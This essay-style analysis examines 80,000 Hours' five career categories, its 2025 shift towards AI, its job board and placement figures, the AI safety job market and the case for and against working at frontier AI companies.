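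These figures can't show what the categories contributed. The in-depth coaching also included about ten hours of new research on each person's questions and sometimes introductions to others 80,000 Hours had coached. 80,000 Hours chose the most altruistic and high-achieving applicants. People who apply for career coaching are often about to change their plans anyway, and 80,000 Hours described no comparison group that went without coaching. The difference between the two rates is three people.

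Significant plan changes are also a poor measure of whether people generated new career options. Someone could make such a change by becoming less sure of an old option, without thinking of a new one. A change also doesn't have to be an improvement. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was uncertain how much better its recommended careers were than what its users would have done otherwise.

### Jobs that fit no category, or two

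Overlap between categories does little harm at this stage. In the 2026 guide, think tanks appear under both research and policy, so a reader may write down the same job twice and cross one out. A gap in the categories is worse because nothing prompts the reader to notice the missing careers.

Information security is the standard example of a skill that the five categories can miss. In *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), 80,000 Hours said the field might be as promising for many people as the organisation's top recommendations, partly because powerful technologies such as bioengineering need protection from theft and misuse. 80,000 Hours left it off the main list because it had not investigated the field much. A security engineer who works through the five categories could easily come up with ideas for donating or managing but none that use their security skills.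 The old category for unusual strengths would have prompted them to start with those skills.

The 2020 list also shows one way round the problem. To compile it, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which paths they thought people undervalued. Their suggestions included AI hardware, the history of large social trends and working as a personal assistant to someone exceptional. The *Career Workbook* adds two more remedies. It asks people to list their strengths and think of paths that use them, and then asks whether any paths fall between well-known categories.

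### The 2019 job-search debate

Readers can also list options in every category and still look in too few places. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), an anonymous author described applying for 20 positions in effective altruism in 12 months without getting an offer. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the 20 paid for any of that time. The author had ranked 16th out of around 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

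The applications included research posts, operations, project management and support for local groups, which fall under at least three of 80,000 Hours' categories. Most of the employers, however, belonged to one small movement. The categories divide careers by type of work, so sorting by them could not have shown this. Sorting by sector, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2013, might have. The author said they would probably have looked for other ways to have an impact sooner if they had known how competitive these jobs were.

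Some of those who replied had similar stories, but one had been hired after about 70 hours of interviews and tests, not counting a paid trial. Another pointed out that scientists with PhDs often spend months looking for work outside effective altruism too, and that some apply for more than 50 professorships. A long search is therefore weak evidence that someone was looking in the wrong place. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had rejected the author twice, agreed that the problem was real and said his organisation had turned away many applicants with impressive CVs because it had little capacity to use them.

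A writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours responded that most people's best options lie outside effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours' articles and job board featured those organisations so often partly because its staff knew them best. The writer also warned against reading its advice as a single ranking of careers. Each person has a different ranking, which depends on what they can do and how others will respond, and 80,000 Hours was trying to help people work out their own.

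Some commenters objected that it was natural to read 80,000 Hours' recommendations as a ranking for the average reader, because it rated problems and career paths separately from personal fit. This seems a fair objection to the priority paths, which 80,000 Hours singled out as especially valuable. It applies less to the categories, although readers who see earning to give at the top of a numbered list could mistake the order for a ranking. 80,000 Hours staff have acknowledged that a concrete list of top options attracts people more than advice on how to make a list, and that they had no great answer to this.

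In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued that the problem had social causes beyond anything 80,000 Hours had written. He said young people in effective altruism admire those who already work at its organisations and want to stay in their social circle, so even accurate advice can leave everyone pursuing the same few jobs. He recommended that most of them spend their first few years building career capital elsewhere, which he said would also help the movement find opportunities it didn't know about. He admitted that many of his claims were unsubstantiated. If he was right about the social pressure, people won't broaden their list of options much by asking for ideas from friends who all belong to the movement.

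### Karnofsky's aptitudes

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another way to divide up careers. He wrote for people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, and sorted careers by aptitude, meaning a set of skills that someone can build in many different jobs. He listed nine:

- building, running and supporting organisations
- politics and bureaucracy
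- research on the most important questions for the long-term future
- communication
- entrepreneurship
- community-building
- software engineering
- information security
- academia

Four of 80,000 Hours' categories have close counterparts in Karnofsky's list. He separates founders from managers and community-builders from communicators, and gives information security its own heading. Earning to give has no heading, and he treats donating as something people can do whatever their aptitude, along with spreading ideas among friends and being ready to change jobs for a good opportunity.

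The main advantage of Karnofsky's list is that people can make progress without first getting a particular job. Someone who wants to communicate can write a blog or work for a local newspaper, and Karnofsky thought they would know roughly how they were doing within two to three years. For research, he guessed that a year of full-time independent work would be enough for someone well suited to it. The 2019 post, by contrast, describes someone whose progress depended on employers' decisions and who received no offer after a year of applications.

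Karnofsky also put less weight on the choice of category than 80,000 Hours, which encourages readers to look for paths that might be ten times better than others. He thought the differences between people within an aptitude were mostly larger than the differences between aptitudes, so he advised people to do what they would succeed at and to take their own interests seriously. If he is right, the biology graduate should worry less about whether policy is better than research and more about which of her 15 options she could become excellent at.

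He acknowledged that his list also has gaps. Someone who does not yet know what they are good at may find it harder to use than a list of ways to help. Like 80,000 Hours in 2013, he recommended using more than one framework.

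## How the categories lead people towards AI safety work

None of the five categories mentions a cause, so someone worried about factory farming and someone worried about AI can use the same headings and list almost no jobs in common. Under government and policy, the first might list a campaign to ban battery cages, and the second might list the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that works on the dangers of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours draws readers towards AI safety work mostly through the material around the categories. Readers meet a ranking of problems before the categories, and career reviews, job listings and advisers afterwards.

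### From a problem to a job

80,000 Hours' 2026 guide discusses which world problem to work on in parts 4 and 5, before introducing the categories in part 6. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. According to its *Half-year update*, the new edition has two extra chapters on AI, covering its effects on the job market and why it is the most pressing issue facing society. Readers who find the case for AI convincing will therefore have chosen a problem before reaching the categories.

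Because 80,000 Hours multiplies its factors, the choice of problem can outweigh all the later ones. Suppose AI is 100 times as pressing as another problem, and the best career category allows ten times the contribution of the worst. Someone equally suited to both would still do ten times as much good working on AI in the worst category as working on the other problem in the best.

Part 6 steers readers only lightly towards AI safety for most of its length. It mentions research on deceptive AI systems and a possible treaty with China on AI, but most of its examples concern other causes, such as smallpox and lead paint. It steers readers more strongly at the end, where it asks what their chosen problem most needs and directs them to 80,000 Hours' problem profiles and career reviews. In the site's 2026 index, the first five career reviews are all about AI, and those on nursing and teaching come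 much further down. There is also a review of AI security, a career that a security engineer might not have found from the categories alone.

80,000 Hours' job board narrows the choice further. Its manager, Conor Barnes, announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly because Barnes hopes people will later use the skills they gain there to work on AI. An experienced manager who cares most about factory farming can still think of ideas in all five categories, but will have to look for vacancies elsewhere. The board links to three alternatives, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

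Barnes also answered the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI. 80,000 Hours argues that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. The neutrality of the categories then becomes an argument for AI, because an operations manager who would do equally well anywhere may as well go where the need is greatest. However, knowledge of a field and enthusiasm for it also affect how well people do. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* explains that AI safety employers often reject experienced managers who know too little about the subject.

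### A software engineer's options

Suppose an American software engineer earns $200,000 at a startup, manages six people and has decided that AI is the most pressing problem. She would probably think of research first. 80,000 Hours describes technical research as a search for ways to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, and for years it has encouraged programmers to enter the field. The archive for 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* includes a 2018 guide by Catherine Olsson, a Google Brain engineer. The startup engineer might build tests for dangerous capabilities at a nonprofit such as METR or Apollo Research.

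For government and policy, she could turn to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Most federal jobs would require her to live in Washington or travel there regularly, and many depend on which party is in power. Her first job might have little to do with AI. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in a policy career to put career capital first, and points out that interns in Congress don't get to specialise in AI risks. She would also run a higher risk of accidentally doing harm than in most other AI governance work. 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but warns that public demand for more regulation doesn't guarantee useful regulation.

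Communicating ideas could mean working as an advocate. Her technical background would give her some credibility, but an expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recommends meeting 50 people in Washington over writing 50 pages. If she lacked political experience, she could spend a year in legislative staffing or public relations first. She would also need patience. California's governor vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill in 2024, and a second became law only in September 2025.

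She could try some advocacy without leaving her current career. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that 80,000 Hours credits with stopping the company's work on AI for military targeting. Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, so the letter's effect may not have lasted.

Her management experience may matter more for organisation-building than her programming does. 80,000 Hours says a top candidate for a senior post might have run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more. Managing six people falls short of that, but she could apply to manage a research project or training programme once she knew more about AI safety.

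Earning to give would let her keep her job and donate, say, $50,000 a year to AI safety organisations. How much this helps depends on what those organisations lack. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and employers already struggle to find managers. If that money arrives, her donation would probably do the most good at a small group the large funders had overlooked.

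The engineer now has five very different kinds of work to consider, but all five would lose much of their value if the judgement about AI they depend on were wrong. The categories have widened her choice of jobs without making her reconsider the problem, so someone unsure about the ranking of problems should repeat the exercise for a second one. Her options also differ in how much she could use elsewhere if she changed her mind. She could take management skills to a malaria charity, but much of what she learned about testing AI models would be useless there.

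### The 2025 change of strategy

80,000 Hours increased its focus on AI in March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours gave three main reasons. It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. It saw a chance to influence the technology before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It also believed it could help more people take that chance, but had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

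The organisation kept its existing articles on other causes online, but said it would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. Staff would choose work by how much it helped AI go well, rather than how closely it was related to AI. Work on pandemics could still qualify, because AI may make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might fail, and said that some people trying to do the most good should still work on other problems.

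Some readers were dismayed, including a commenter called Rocky, who replied to the 80,000 Hours announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rocky welcomed the AI work but wanted it to have a separate name and organisation, arguing that smaller groups could not quickly replace 80,000 Hours, which had 13 years of experience and public trust. Rocky also said the change might keep people out of fields such as nuclear security, which could matter even more if AGI was close. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website but still had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and that the site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member added that the guide would still help people set their own priorities.

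In another reply, Binksmith said an explicit focus on AGI could make the organisation's views clearer to readers. This helps because people can more easily allow for a bias they know about. But it doesn't help people who can't judge the ranking for themselves, which includes most people choosing a first job. They have to trust either 80,000 Hours or someone who disagrees with it. Koehler, who also works there, acknowledged that it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a goal with enough focus to succeed.

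A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours could promise to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a particular test by 2030. The organisation had said only that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. Published thresholds would let outsiders check whether it was following the evidence, and would be harder to reinterpret later.

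80,000 Hours has since changed its forecast. According to a note on the page, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, and now refers to the next decade. The organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it puts the chance of each below 50%. Six months later, Barnes narrowed the job board because models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos had improved faster than he expected. He now thought a plateau in AI progress was very unlikely. He accepted that progress on other problems was much easier to make, but did not think this outweighed the urgency of AI.

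### Evidence of influence

The table shows the latest figures on how many people 80,000 Hours reaches and helps into jobs. The click data come from the July 2026 announcement, and the employer survey comes from the half-year update. The other figures come from a review that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Job-board users who clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant roles after the 2025 change | About 88% | 80,000 Hours |
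| New placements credited to the job board | About 181 | 80,000 Hours, in a survey of 91 organisations |
| Employers' top candidates who came from the job board | About 20.8% | 45 organisations in the same survey |
| Advising in 2024 | 1,317 calls, 9,444 applications | 80,000 Hours |
| Placements that headhunting helped bring about, 2023 to mid-2025 | 24 from 491 searches | 80,000 Hours |
| People who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism, 2024 | 59% | EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities |

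The 88% figure is a share of users, so AI's share of the listings could be higher or lower. Barnes cited it to show that the audience was already focused on AI. But 80,000 Hours was testing ways to make AI roles more prominent on its job board over the same period, so the clicks partly reflect what it chose to show.

The 181 placements include fellowships and volunteer positions, and some were probably outside AI. 80,000 Hours expects its totals to be too low because it hears about placements late and never hears about many of them. But some of these people would have found the same vacancy, or a similar one, without the board.

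The headhunting figure is better evidence of causation. For the 15 most recent cases, 80,000 Hours checked that the employer had not been considering the candidate and that the candidate had not applied by another route. But only about 5% of searches led to a placement it could count. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours said about half the people hired for jobs it had tried to fill had never been in its database. Many people evidently get these jobs without its headhunters, though some may have read its articles.

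The EA Survey covers how people came to effective altruism, not how they entered AI safety. It also relies on their memories and leaves out anyone who read 80,000 Hours and lost interest. Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, says on 80,000 Hours' *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future* that advising showed him more job options than he had realised. Individual stories like his illustrate what advising is supposed to do, but they are also selective, because an organisation naturally features its satisfied clients.

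Advising would be the easiest programme to test. 80,000 Hours receives about seven applications for every call, so it could choose at random among borderline applicants and, two years later, compare the jobs of those it chose with the jobs of those it didn't.

Such a test still wouldn't isolate the effect of the categories, because many people now find the organisation in other ways. By September 2025, its video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views. Someone who watches it and then opens the job board may never see the five categories.

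### The AI safety job market

The categories may be most useful to people who already want to work on AI. 80,000 Hours says the field has historically attracted analytical people who drift towards research. But in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grant-maker, employers reported the most difficulty finding senior managers and operations staff, such as chief operating officers and chiefs of staff. One expert had much more trouble finding good programme managers than researchers, because fewer people wanted the job. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about fieldbuilding, which means developing talent and infrastructure for AI safety. An engineer who fills in all five headings is more likely to notice these jobs than one who assumes that AI safety means research.

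Many applicants still struggle to find work. Jobseeker renee t, who had just finished a bootcamp and was looking for operations jobs in AI safety, found it hard to reconcile the supposedly urgent need for generalists with candidates' experiences. Employers told 80,000 Hours that its job board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024, although their median satisfaction remained 8 out of 10. In 2025, the number of headhunting searches 80,000 Hours could run was limited mainly by the number of impactful roles.

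These reports are compatible if the shortage is mainly of senior people. Employers want candidates with experience managing a growing organisation and extensive knowledge of AI safety. Few people have both, and a recent graduate interested in operations has neither. 80,000 Hours describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which candidates need to show good judgement about AI safety but have few ways to do so from outside the field. Employers often rely on referrals and people they meet at conferences, which favours candidates who are already well connected.

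The evidence on advocacy is even harder to apply to an individual. In another survey, AI safety leaders rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that the field needs more talented people, but an under-resourced field may also lack the money to pay them. The same review warns that the job market is still small. Employers also gain from a larger pool of applicants, while the applicants bear most of the burden of rejection. Before leaving her startup, our engineer would learn more by asking three or four organisations whether they would consider someone with her experience than from any survey of the field.

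### Jobs at frontier AI companies

A job in AI can fit one of the five categories and still make a catastrophe more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) discusses companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. These companies are competing to create very powerful AI, and most of their staff help them get there sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe.

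80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at AI companies are among the best available, especially in safety research, information security and policies for releasing new models. Staff there have access to stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding most other jobs at these companies, including operations, communications and human resources, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. People with operations skills, which safety nonprofits urgently need, could therefore do harm by working at an AI company.

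Safety work is hard to separate from work that speeds up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the whole industry. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree. Slowing AI research can also do harm, because if computing power keeps growing in the meantime, later progress could be more sudden and give society less time to adapt.

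Some people defend taking a job that advances AI to gain experience for safety work. One anonymous expert told 80,000 Hours that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by only 1/6,000. This treats all authors as equally influential, but someone hired by a leading company may well contribute more than average. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to excuse unethical work. It also rejects the claim that someone else would do the job anyway, which Todd and Farquhar used in 2012 to defend controversial careers. The person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful.

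80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* points to people who left OpenAI for work elsewhere, such as Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Her case shows that experience at an AI company can be useful in government. But such examples omit anyone who meant to leave but stayed, and 80,000 Hours warns that high pay and colleagues' influence make leaving harder.

Events at OpenAI in 2024 made the question more pressing. Several senior safety staff resigned that spring, citing a lack of support, and their team had reportedly not received computing power that the company had promised. OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped after a public outcry. In July, Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. Barnes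 replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that the only OpenAI roles now on the board were in safety and security.

80,000 Hours published a revised version of its review that August. Arden Koehler (2024) explained that the events of the previous year had made staff more concerned about work at these companies. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had said that "many roles" offered a high potential for impact, but in the new version it said "some". The organisation also recommended Karnofsky's article on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and disclosed in a footnote that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

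Listing only safety and security roles is a reasonable compromise if these jobs reduce risk more than they speed up AI. But applicants may not end up in the listed job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try out for other roles instead.
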